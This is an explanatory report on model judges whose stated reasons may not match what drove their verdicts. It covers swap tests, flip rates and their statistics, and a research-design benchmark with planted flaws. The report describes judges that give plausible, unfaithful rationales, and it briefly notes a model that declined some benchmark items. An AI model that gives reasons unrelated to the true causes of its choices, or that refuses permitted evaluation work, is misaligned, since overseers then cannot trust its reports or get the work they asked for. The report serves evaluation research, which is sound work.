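# When a model judge's stated reasons follow the label and not the content

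## Model judges, their verdicts and their reasons

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A model judge is a language model that a person or another program uses to score answers or choose the better one, often when other language models wrote the answers. The judge returns a verdict, which is the score or choice, and usually a rationale, which is text giving reasons for the verdict. The verdict can depend on an answer's position in the prompt or the name attached to it, while the rationale mentions only accuracy, detail and clarity. A reader who uses that rationale to learn why the judge chose as it did will be misled about the judge, even if everything the rationale states about the answers is true.

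Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They wanted a cheaper substitute for human raters of chat assistants, because it is extremely hard to write a rule-based program that can mark open-ended answers. They claimed that model judges scale, because they reduce the need for human labour, and that they make scores explainable, because they give reasons along with them. The second advantage depends on the reasons being related to the scores.

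Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write a judgment as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. The judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two and listwise with more. The result may be a score for each candidate, a ranking, or a selection of the best. Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this problem, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairs are especially useful for studying a judge's reasons because an experimenter can swap the two answers without changing their wording.

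### Where judges are at work

Companies and researchers use judges to rank models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, does this in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, where models produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for real-world tasks from 44 occupations. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it picks one judge from a panel of three leading models for each comparison and shows it the task and two submissions, randomly labeled "Submission A" and "Submission B". It then converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. Over many comparisons, the random assignment keeps a judge's preference for one position from helping any particular model, but a single verdict may still depend on position.

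Judges also supply the signal from which other models learn. Li and colleagues describe using judges to label answers for helpfulness and to generate or filter training data. Reinforcement learning uses their verdicts more directly. The model in training writes several answers to the same query, a judge assesses them, and the training procedure makes answers like the better-rated ones more probable. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that pairs every answer to a query with every other and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward. The judge is told to give the winner's number and no explanation. *MatrixReward* (2026) has its judge return A, B or a tie on each of a list of criteria, again without reasons, and instructs it not to infer quality "from position, length, or formatting alone". Judging every pair in both orders would double the number of requests. Omitting reasons prevents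 them from misleading anyone, but it also means that a judge's preference for one position can affect training with no written reasons to inspect.

A newer use of model judges is grading research. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) starts from the goal of automating part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. This automation needs models that can criticise, rank or discard proposed experiments before anyone spends money running them. The paper's test shows a judge a research question and two experiment designs and asks which design is methodologically sounder. The judge's reasons matter more here than in a league table, because a researcher may rewrite a design in response to them.

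### One pairwise judgment

The input to a pairwise judgment consists of an instruction, usually a question, and two answers. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues asks for a short comparison first and then for a verdict of A, B or tie. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. An invented prompt, shorter than most real ones, might read:

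> Compare the two responses to the question below. State which is better, A or B, and explain your choice in two sentences.
>
> Question: My wooden door sticks every summer. How do I fix it?
>
> Response A: Wood swells in humid air. Rub candle wax along the edge that catches. If the door still sticks, plane off a millimetre and paint the bare wood so it absorbs less moisture.
>
> Response B: Slide a sheet of paper round the closed door to find the spot that rubs. Tighten the hinge screws first. If that does not help, sand the spot until the door closes.

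The judge's reply was "A. Response A explains why the door sticks and ends with a repair that lasts, because paint keeps moisture out of the wood. Response B is practical but never mentions humidity, so the door may stick again next year."

The letter at the start is the verdict, and the two sentences after it are the rationale. Both sentences are fair comments on the answers, and a person choosing between these two pieces of advice could well have written them.

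### Content, slot and label

The winning answer's content, slot or label could have led to the verdict. The content is the advice about wax and paint. The slot is the answer's position in the prompt, in this case first. The label is the tag "Response A". In some prompts, the label also names the model that wrote the answer, gives the answer's date, or describes it as the work of an expert.

In an ordinary prompt, the first answer is always labeled A, so slot and label always match. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to label the first answer B in some prompts. The table covers three imaginary judges. One looks only at content and prefers the wax answer, one always picks the first slot, and one always picks the letter A.

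| Arrangement | Judge that follows content | Judge that follows slot | Judge that follows label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax answer first, as A; hinge answer second, as B | wax | wax | wax |
| Hinge answer first, as A; wax answer second, as B | wax | hinge | hinge |
| Wax answer first, as B; hinge answer second, as A | wax | wax | hinge |
| Hinge answer first, as B; wax answer second, as A | wax | hinge | wax |

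All three judges agree in the first row, which is the invented prompt above, so we can't tell from a single judgment which kind of judge made it. The first two rows are the swap test, in which a judge compares the same pair twice, with the order exchanged the second time. The test identifies judges that ignore content, but it doesn't separate the slot follower from the label follower. Real judges are mixtures, and a judge may go by content when one answer is plainly better and by slot when the two are close.

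Slot and label are examples of cues, features of the prompt that should not affect the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn this "should not" into a definition. Let X stand for the texts under judgment, C for the cues, r for the verdict and e for the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if, with the texts held fixed, changing the cues changes neither the probabilities of the verdicts nor the average of any measurable property φ of the explanation:

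Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The property φ might be how often the explanation praises an answer's detail. A judge that chooses the same answer under a new label but defends it differently satisfies the first condition and fails the second. The definition uses probabilities because a model can reply differently to the same prompt, so one changed verdict may be due to chance.

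A doctor's name on medical advice is some evidence that the advice is sound. It counts as a cue only because the judge's task is to compare the texts as they stand. Tapwal and colleagues include length and a confident tone among the cues, but this report treats them as content because they are properties of the text itself, even when a judge gives them too much weight.

### Plausible and faithful rationales

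Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. A model judge's rationale is faithful if it names what produced the verdict. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations from examples. The component becomes good at producing convincing text, but nothing makes that text match how the system decides. They also consider a court in which a human judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the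 misplaced trust has legal consequences.

The invented reply about the door shows how a rationale can describe the answers accurately and still be unfaithful. The wax answer does explain why the door sticks, and the hinge answer does omit humidity. But if the judge picks whichever answer comes first when two are this close, the hinge answer will win once the order is swapped, even though neither answer has changed. In that case, the judge's verdict was based on the order of the answers and not on the difference the rationale cites.

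A judge can nearly always find material for such a rationale, because two competent answers differ in many respects and some of the differences favour each side. If the hinge answer had won, the judge could have praised it just as truthfully for locating the fault and trying the cheapest repair first. Checking a rationale against the two answers therefore tests whether it describes them correctly, but its faithfulness depends on what the verdict would have been if the slot, the label or the praised feature had been different. One could test this by deleting the sentence about humidity, for instance, and seeing whether the wax answer still wins.

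Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model decides would need no explanation, and people who don't understand it can report only how convincing the explanation seems. Researchers have to use indirect tests instead. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

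Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring faithfulness in degrees instead of as a yes or no. Any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two diverge. Degrees suit judges that decide on mixed grounds. If content narrowed the choice and the slot then decided it, a rationale about content explains part of the verdict.

### Unfaithful, mistaken or lying

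A factual error is a false statement about the answers. If the reply had claimed that the hinge answer never explains how to find the place that rubs, any reader could have refuted it from the prompt. The false claim might still be faithful. If the judge's processing missed the sheet of paper, and the hinge answer lost as a result, then the rationale gives the true cause of a bad decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for explanations in general. A model may give a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects how it got there, and it may give a convincing explanation that leaves out what influenced it.

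The two faults also have different consequences for someone who acts on the rationale. Whoever wrote the hinge answer might read that it lost because it didn't mention humidity, and add a remark about it. If the verdict depended on the slot, that addition would not help.

To lie is to believe one thing and state another in order to mislead. For a judge to lie about its verdict, the model would have to represent somewhere that the slot determined the verdict, and cite humidity to hide that. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. If they are right, a rationale can be unfaithful without the model concealing anything. Their argument does not rule out deception in a particular case, but it means that a mismatch between a judge's stated reasons and the causes of its verdict is not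 enough to establish deception.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the system picks one and adds it to the text. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) write this for a pairwise judge as aₜ ~ π(· | x, y_A, y_B, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), where the model π draws token number t given the prompt x, the two answers y_A and y_B, and every token it has already written. In the reply about the door, the first token was the letter A, so every later word was conditioned on a text that already gave A as the verdict. People who have just chosen A rarely go on to argue for B, so the most likely continuation is a case for A. Reasons that follow a verdict can therefore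 be post-hoc, meaning composed to fit a choice already settled on other grounds. They need not be, because the two answers are still in the prompt, and the same features that made the letter A probable may also shape the sentences after it. Many current judges also write a long stretch of reasoning before the visible reply, so the first letter a reader sees may come long after the first token. Putting the reasons first conditions the verdict on them, but slot and label are in the prompt before either, and it takes experiments to find out whether this order yields more faithful reasons.

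## The same two answers shown in both orders

The swap test needs only one more request than an ordinary judgment, and no human raters. In the second request, the experimenter swaps the wax and hinge answers and changes nothing else, so the first text is still called Response A. Each request starts a new conversation, so the judge has no record of its earlier verdict.

The experimenter then has to translate the letters back into answers. "A" means the wax answer in the first request and the hinge answer in the second, so a judge that replies "A" twice has preferred a different answer each time, and one that replies "A" and then "B" has preferred the wax answer both times. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) give a separate translation rule for each order in *BayesJudge*, with C meaning a tie in both. Without this step, a judge that always preferred the same answer would seem to change its choice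 on every pair.

If the judge has to pick a winner, a pair can come out in four ways: the wax answer wins twice, the hinge answer wins twice, the first slot wins twice, or the second slot wins twice. A win for the same slot in both orders is a position flip. If the judge can declare a tie, it may prefer an answer in one order and declare a tie in the other, and studies differ on how they count that.

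### A hundred pairs

The position flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead uses position consistency, the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Without ties, the two add up to one.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. The same answer wins twice in 64 pairs, the first slot wins twice in 30, and the second slot wins twice in 6. The flip rate is 36% and the position consistency is 0.64. Neither number shows which way the judge leans, so Shi and colleagues add preference fairness. It runs from −1, when every pair goes to the first slot, to 1, when every pair goes to the second. Let F be the number of pairs in which the first slot wins twice and S the number in which the second slot does. They multiply each count by its share of the flips and subtract:

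PF_raw = S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S)

They then rescale the result to range from −1 to 1. The formula reduces to S − F, which in the example is 6 − 30 = −24. Dividing by the 100 pairs gives −0.24. A judge with 18 flips in each direction would score 0, which Shi and colleagues call preference fair, even though it flips on 36 of the 100 pairs.

The −0.24 also measures the advantage of being shown first. Suppose one model wrote an answer in every pair, and the 64 consistent pairs split evenly between it and its rivals. It wins 32 + 30 = 62 comparisons if its answers always come first and 32 + 6 = 38 if they always come second, a difference of 24.

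The test also gives a minimum error rate for the judge without anyone having to decide which answers are better. At most one verdict on a flipped pair can be right. With 36 flipped pairs, at least 36 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the judge's accuracy is 82% at best. It may be lower, because a judge can also choose the worse answer twice. If two answers are equally good, the correct verdict is a tie and both forced choices are wrong, so the minimum still holds. Randomising the order doesn't lower this minimum, but only spreads the errors more evenly over the models being compared.

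Many people who run both orders record a tie when the judge picks a different answer in each, as Zheng and colleagues did. This is sensible for ranking models, but the judge will have written a rationale for preferring each answer, and neither rationale supports a tie.

### Flips that chance would produce anyway

Some pairs would flip by chance even if order had no influence. To find out how many, the experimenter sends each request a second time without changing it, a test called the same-order repeat.

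Let p be the probability that the wax answer wins when it stands first, and q the probability that it wins when it stands second. A swap produces two different winners with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). A repeat produces two different winners with probability 2p(1 − p) in one order and 2q(1 − q) in the other, which averages p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves a simple remainder:

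[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

So the winner changes more often in swaps than in repeats, and the difference is the square of the slot's effect. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the winner changes in 50% of swaps and 41% of repeats. Most of the 50% is chance, so attributing all of it to order would overstate the effect. The 9-point difference understates it, because order changes the wax answer's chance of winning by 30 points.

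The direction of the flips provides a second check, without repeating either order. If the judge picks a given answer with probability p when it is shown first and q when it is shown second, the first slot wins both times with probability p(1 − q) and the second slot with probability q(1 − p), a difference of p − q. For a judge that ignores order, p equals q, so flips are equally likely to favour either slot. Such a judge would split 36 flips at least as unevenly as 30 to 6 less than once in ten thousand tries.

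Shi and colleagues ran repeated trials at temperature 1, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Their repetition stability score is the average share of trials that give the most frequent verdict on a pair. Most of their fifteen judges scored above 0.85, compared with the 0.75 that coin tosses would average with three trials and two options. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.95 on MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat assistants, which means that two repeats disagreed about 10% of the time. On the same benchmark, it changed its preferred answer in 30% of swaps, so chance accounts for some of those changes but not most of them.

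Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used far more repeats. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two answers fifty times on each of 29 questions, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. This figure is not a position flip rate, because on a question where 13.6% of the verdicts are in the minority, two verdicts drawn at random disagree nearly a quarter of the time. Yagubyan also randomised the order from trial to trial, so the figure mixes chance with slot effects and does not measure same-order repeats alone.

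Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model takes the most probable token at every step, cut the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining cases to small numerical differences on the provider's servers. If the order of the answers still varied in those trials, a preference for the first slot could also explain them. A judge that always picks the first slot would split its verdicts evenly between the two answers, and GPT-4.1-mini did reach 50% on one question.

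### What a flip implies about the two rationales

Suppose the judge prefers the wax answer because it is "more concise" and, after the swap, prefers the hinge answer for the same reason. The answers have not changed, and they can't each be more concise than the other, so at least one of the rationales is false. A reader who sees both rationales can tell this without knowing anything about the model, but a reader who sees only one may not notice.

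Many flips don't have to involve such a contradiction. The judge may choose the wax answer because it is "more detailed" about the cause, then choose the hinge answer after the swap because it is "more concise". Both statements can be true. If they are also the real reasons for the verdicts, the judge changed how much weight it gave to each quality. Call the wax answer's lead in detail D and the hinge answer's lead in concision K. The wax answer wins when the weight on detail times D exceeds the weight on concision times K. A swap doesn't change D or K, so a reversed verdict means that the ratio of the weights changed, and the requests differed only in the order of the answers and the random sampling of the judge's output.

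Either way, the rationales are incomplete. The wax answer was just as detailed in the request where it lost, so its detail was not enough for it to win. A full explanation of its win would also have to include that it was shown first, or that the judge might have chosen the other answer on another try.

A flip doesn't show which of the two rationales is further from the truth, and here it helps to put numbers on content and slot. Zhang and colleagues give each pair a preference strength θ, which follows the answers wherever they stand, and give each judge a position bias β, which follows the first slot. Leaving ties out, the log-odds of the wax answer winning are then:

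ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2θ + 2β when it stands first

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 2θ − 2β when it stands second

Adding the two lines gives θ, and subtracting them gives β. If the wax answer wins 80% of the time in the first slot and 40% in the second, θ is about 0.25 and β about 0.45. With β set to zero, the wax answer would win 62% of the time. So this judge mildly prefers the wax answer and more strongly favors whichever answer comes first. When the wax answer wins from the first slot, a rationale about its merits gives part of the cause. But when the hinge answer wins from the first slot, it wins despite the judge's preference for the wax answer, so a rationale about its merits leaves out the deciding factor, its position. A single order yields only the sum θ + β. Zhang and colleagues prove that no amount of data from one order can separate the two, since a larger θ with a smaller β would predict the same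 verdicts.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call shifts in how a judge weighs criteria "situational preference", meaning that the judge has no fixed standard for a question and in effect makes one up for each comparison. To test this, they had judges write their own criteria for a question before comparing any answers to it, and inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%. That fits the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained. Either shifting criteria are a minor cause, or writing criteria down does little to keep the judge's weighing of them fixed.

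In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed annotators a judge's rationale without the question or the answers and asked which answer it favoured. Where the judge's verdict had gone against the human label, the annotators recovered that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. If a judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, a check that each rationale supports its verdict would therefore usually pass both. Mikhailov and colleagues ran their swap test without rationales, so it provides no pairs of arguments to compare.

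### Flip rates in 2026

In April, Lech Mazur (2026) launched the LLM Position Bias Benchmark, which is devoted to the swap test. Judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median model flipped in 45% of the pairs that the benchmark counts as decisive, and GPT-5.4 was worst at 66%. A judge that chose at random would flip on half the pairs, so a rate well above 50% requires a bias toward one position.

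Two other sets of measurements show which slot won. Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the answers in 2,205 comparisons across seven languages, with twelve judges giving verdicts on five criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. Zhang and colleagues had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries at temperature 0, replying with a single letter. Both studies allowed ties. The last column of the table covers the remaining pairs, in which the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

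| Judge | Texts compared | Verdict unchanged | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Assistants' answers | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Assistants' answers | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | Assistants' answers | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Assistants' answers | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
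| GPT-4o-mini | Assistants' answers | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Assistants' answers | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| Mean of all twelve judges | Assistants' answers | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | News summaries | 85.8% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | News summaries | 67.1% | 2.7% | 27.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | News summaries | 9.2% | 0.1% | 79.4% | 11.3% |

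The last column matters when comparing studies, because one that reports "inconsistency" and one that reports "flips" may differ by 16 percentage points on identical data. On average, the twelve judges changed their verdict in 35.2% of comparisons but reversed it in only 19.2%. In the other changes, one of the two verdicts was a tie.

Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred whichever summary came second in 794 of the 1,000 pairs, and whichever came first in only one pair. In that set-up, a verdict given in a single order carries almost no information about the summaries. The judges at the top of the table are a real improvement on the small judges further down, but they still pick the same slot twice in a few of every hundred comparisons. Mikhailov and colleagues collected one reply per judge and order, so an unknown part of these low rates is due to chance.

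GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict about 67% of the time in two studies, but it leaned toward the first slot when it judged assistants' answers and toward the second when it judged summaries. Yagubyan also found a lean toward the first slot. The answer counted as first won the majority on 21 of 29 questions, where an even split would give 14 or 15. However, GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in every pair, and Yagubyan notes that a preference for its own writing could explain part of the result. Such a preference can't explain the reversal between the two larger studies, because a swap puts each text in each slot once. Shi and colleagues saw GPT-4 lean slightly toward the second slot on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench, a set of software development tasks.

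The lean also varies within a single study. Mikhailov and colleagues score it from −1 (always second) to +1 (always first), and the average over their judges was +0.20 for relevance but +0.06 for naturalness. The lean was about +0.2 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and less than half that in Hindi, Yoruba and French. So a judge's bias measured on one task should not be subtracted from its scores on another.

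Scoring answers one at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of the scores in the scoring guide can still bias the judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges a single text and a list of five scores to choose from, each with a description. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

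### Why close pairs flip most

GPT-5 favoured the same slot in both orders in about 7% of comparisons between assistants' answers, while GPT-5.4 flipped in 66% of the story pairs. The models are different and the two studies count differently, but much of the gap is probably due to the material, since two light edits of one story give a judge very little reason to prefer either.

Zhang and colleagues' model explains why this should matter. Take a judge with β = 0.45, as in the example above. If it rates two answers equally (θ = 0), the one in the first slot wins 71% of the time, and the verdict flips in about 59% of swaps. If it rates one answer much higher (θ = 2), that answer wins 99% of the time in the first slot and 96% in the second, and the verdict flips in about 5% of swaps. The slot has the same pull in both cases, but it changes the verdict far less often when the judge rates one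 answer much higher.

Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate against a fixed opponent and one half. As expected, judges were more consistent where the gap was large. But part of this pattern follows from how the gap is calculated. They count a flipped pair as half a win for each side, so a model whose pairs all flip has a win rate of exactly one half and a gap of zero, however good its answers are. The gap can never exceed half the position consistency, so the two would rise together to some extent even if the closeness of the answers had no effect on the judge.

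Feng and colleagues avoid this circularity by fixing how close the answers are before any judge sees them. In the easy half of their test, six models of very different ability each answer a question. In the hard half, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes all six answers. Researchers who compared a sample by hand took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy half and 10.4 on the hard half. The judges' inconsistency roughly tripled from easy to hard, and even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, changed their preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Human raters did no better by the same measure and were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs on complex tasks.

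The hard half resembles reinforcement learning, where all the answers also come from one model. A low flip rate on a benchmark of mixed models is weak evidence of how the judge behaves in reinforcement learning, or on answers of similar quality, where readers most want a reason.

### Slot or name?

An ordinary swap test can't distinguish a judge that favors a position from one that favors a letter. Zhang and colleagues always called the first summary "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so their counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 can't show whether it preferred the second position or the letter B.

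Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, found this problem by accident. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to classify snippets of film reviews, with the choices "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive". The model got 100% of the positive snippets right and 15% of the negative ones. It might have favored positive answers, so they swapped the words to offer "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". The model then tended to answer "Negative". An ordinary swap test would have stopped there and wrongly concluded that the model preferred the last option. But when Papadatos and Freedman printed the (B) line above the (A) line, the model chose the top line, which showed that it was following the letter B.

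Separating slot from name in a pairwise judgment takes all four arrangements of the wax and hinge answers. Because each text then stands first equally often under each name, the merits of the texts cancel out of the averages, and a judge free of both influences would pick the first answer 50% of the time. Suppose that the first answer wins 70% of the time when its name is A and 55% when its name is B. Let s be the number of points that the first slot adds and n the number that the letter A adds, with the letter B taking away as much:

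50 + s + n = 70

50 + s − n = 55

Adding the equations gives s = 12.5, and subtracting them gives n = 7.5. In this invented case the slot has a larger effect than the name, but in an ordinary swap test all 20 points would have looked like an effect of the slot.

The calculation assumes that the two influences add up. The two win rates cannot test this assumption, because two unknowns can always be chosen to fit them. The assumption may not hold, since Papadatos and Freedman noticed that Llama 2 became less confident when (B) was placed above (A), and suggested that this unusual layout confuses the model. If so, part of the drop from 70% to 55% would reflect confusion rather than a preference for the letter A.

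A third set of names would help settle this. If the names themselves don't bias the judge, the additive reading predicts that the first answer wins 62.5% of the time, and a clearly different result would mean that slot and name interact. Choosing such names takes care. Papadatos and Freedman replaced their letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", and Llama 2 then got 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones right. The change removed the letter B, but it also gave each choice a letter that matched its meaning, so both may have contributed to the improvement.

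## Opposite arguments about the same research design

When a judge flips between two pieces of advice about a sticking door, nobody can be sure which verdict was wrong. *Tampered ML*, by Ebadian and colleagues, uses pairs in which one answer should be better. Each of the 1,858 pairs consists of an experiment proposal, reconstructed from a published machine-learning paper, and a copy with one planted flaw. Twenty-two models judged the pairs in both orders. The median edit changes only 2% of the text, so the judge has little to discuss besides the flaw, and a reader can compare what the same judge wrote about the same passage in each order.

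### How the pairs are made

The proposals come from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first screened the papers, checking, for example, that each had a testable hypothesis. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the proposals, planned a flaw for each and edited it into a copy. For example, in a practice pair for human reviewers, one design tunes its settings on the test set, the data reserved for measuring final performance, which would inflate its reported accuracy. The pair also contains a harmless phrase about "following established best practices", which sounds rigorous but changes nothing.

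Further automatic checks removed edits that would not change the experiment, flaws that a reader could detect only by reading the paper, and wording that revealed which copy had been tampered with. Opus 4.6 did most of this checking too, so a flaw it misunderstood could pass every stage.

Ebadian and colleagues therefore asked people with graduate training in machine learning to review 210 pairs, one reviewer to a pair. For each pair, the reviewer first chose the sounder design without knowing which one contained the planted flaw, then read a description of the flaw and decided whether it was real and serious. The reviewers accepted 166 pairs (79%). The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed, and reviewers accepted those less often. After correcting for this, the estimated acceptance rate for the whole benchmark is 86% (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%).

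The reviewers' blind choices are less reassuring. They picked the original in 123 pairs (59%) and the tampered copy in 73, and could not decide on 14. After reading the description, they accepted the flaw as valid in 46 of those 73 pairs. They may have overlooked the flaw at first, or the description may have swayed them. When they rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse.

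This limits the scores. If 14% of the pairs have no clearly better design, a judge would score 93% if it were right on every valid pair and, for each of the others, picked a design at random and kept to that choice.

### Right in one order, right in both

Per-order accuracy is the share of single verdicts that pick the original. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the original both times. If b is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and o the share it gets right in only one, then:

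per-order accuracy = b + o/2

both-orders accuracy = b

Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on about 43% of the pairs and in only one order on 871 pairs (47%), so its per-order accuracy was about 66%. On the remaining 10%, it chose the tampered copy in both orders. It therefore chose the same design in both orders on only 53% of the pairs, and it was right on about four in five of those. A judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time per order and in both orders on 25% of the pairs, while one that always chose the first design would also be right 50% of the time per order but never in both.

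A low both-orders score doesn't prove that order is responsible. Two independent attempts, each with a 66% chance of success, would both succeed 44% of the time, which is almost exactly Opus 4.6's score. But pairs differ in difficulty, and a judge that finds a pair easy in one order should find it easy in the other, which would raise the score above 44%. Something offset that effect, and Ebadian and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had the strongest position bias. In the most extreme case, where the design shown first won both times in all 871 pairs, Opus 4.6 would have been right on 90% of pairs with the original first and 43% with the original second. Order can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side of a debate 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

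Claude Opus 5 did much better and was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 is harder to score because it declined some of the items. If a model declines a share d of the pairs and is right in both orders on a share c of the rest, it scores c if refusals are left out and c(1 − d) if they count as failures. Other testers had the same difficulty. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, and that the firm included those answers in the score. With 8% refusals, a model that got 80% of the other pairs right would score 80% by the first method and 74% by the second.

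### For and against the same rule

One published example concerns an exclusion rule, which determines what an analysis leaves out. The model called the rule a red flag in one order and a strength in the other, although the rule's wording had not changed. This goes further than a shift in the weight given to detail or concision, because the judge reversed its assessment of a single feature.

Such reversals are easy to write because most choices in an experiment have a benefit and a drawback. Suppose researchers test whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. They withhold more and more combinations from training and measure how well the model handles them. They could keep the total number of training examples fixed, or they could keep the number per combination fixed so that every combination gets equal practice. The second design has a serious flaw, because the total shrinks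 as the researchers withhold more combinations, so a drop in performance may be due to having less data. But a critic can also object to the fixed total, because each remaining combination then gets more practice. Both objections are true, so a judge that had already settled on either design could make a respectable case for it. To judge the designs properly, it has to decide which problem weakens the conclusion more.

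Ebadian and colleagues found that models often failed at this weighing. In many of the wrong verdicts they examined, the model had named the relevant issue and used the right concepts, but it then dismissed the flaw as standard practice or let some lesser issue decide. They describe several recurring mistakes:

- The model treats a more specific design as a more rigorous one, even when the added detail is the flaw.
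- It treats common practice in the field as evidence that a method is valid.
- It repeats the tampered proposal's own justification. In the invented experiment, it would praise the second design for giving every combination equal practice.
- It applies a real principle of method in the wrong setting or the wrong direction.
- It relies on what it remembers of the original paper instead of the proposal in front of it.

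Some of these mistakes are compatible with a faithful rationale. But a judge that treats detail as a sign of rigour should prefer the more detailed design in both orders. Opus 4.6 chose the tampered copy in both orders on only about 10% of the pairs, so a consistent preference for specificity or convention can explain at most a minority of its errors. On the 47% where its verdict changed with the order, the specific details were present both times. If it cites them only when the tampered copy wins, they are at best part of the reason for its verdict.

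### When the rationale names the planted flaw

The strongest evidence in the judges' favour comes from an audit of their reasons. Ebadian and colleagues took all 8,781 cases, from 19 of the models, in which a model was right in exactly one order. They wanted to know whether these correct verdicts were flukes, where the model favoured the first slot and the original happened to be there. Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether the judge's reasoning in the order it got right matched a description of the planted flaw.

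To count as an exact match, a rationale had to identify the same element of the design and the same change to it, and give the same explanation of why the change does harm. A vague remark that something "could be a confound" did not qualify, and the auditor had to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Even so, 85.5% of the rationales were exact matches. Another 14.4% identified the right element but gave a different reason, and only 8 rationales identified no flaw.

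The table gives the results for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Pairs right in one order only | Share of all pairs | Rationale names the flaw exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% | 92.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 605 | 33% | 87.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 532 | 29% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% | 86.4% |
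| All 19 judges | 8,781 | 25% | 85.5% |

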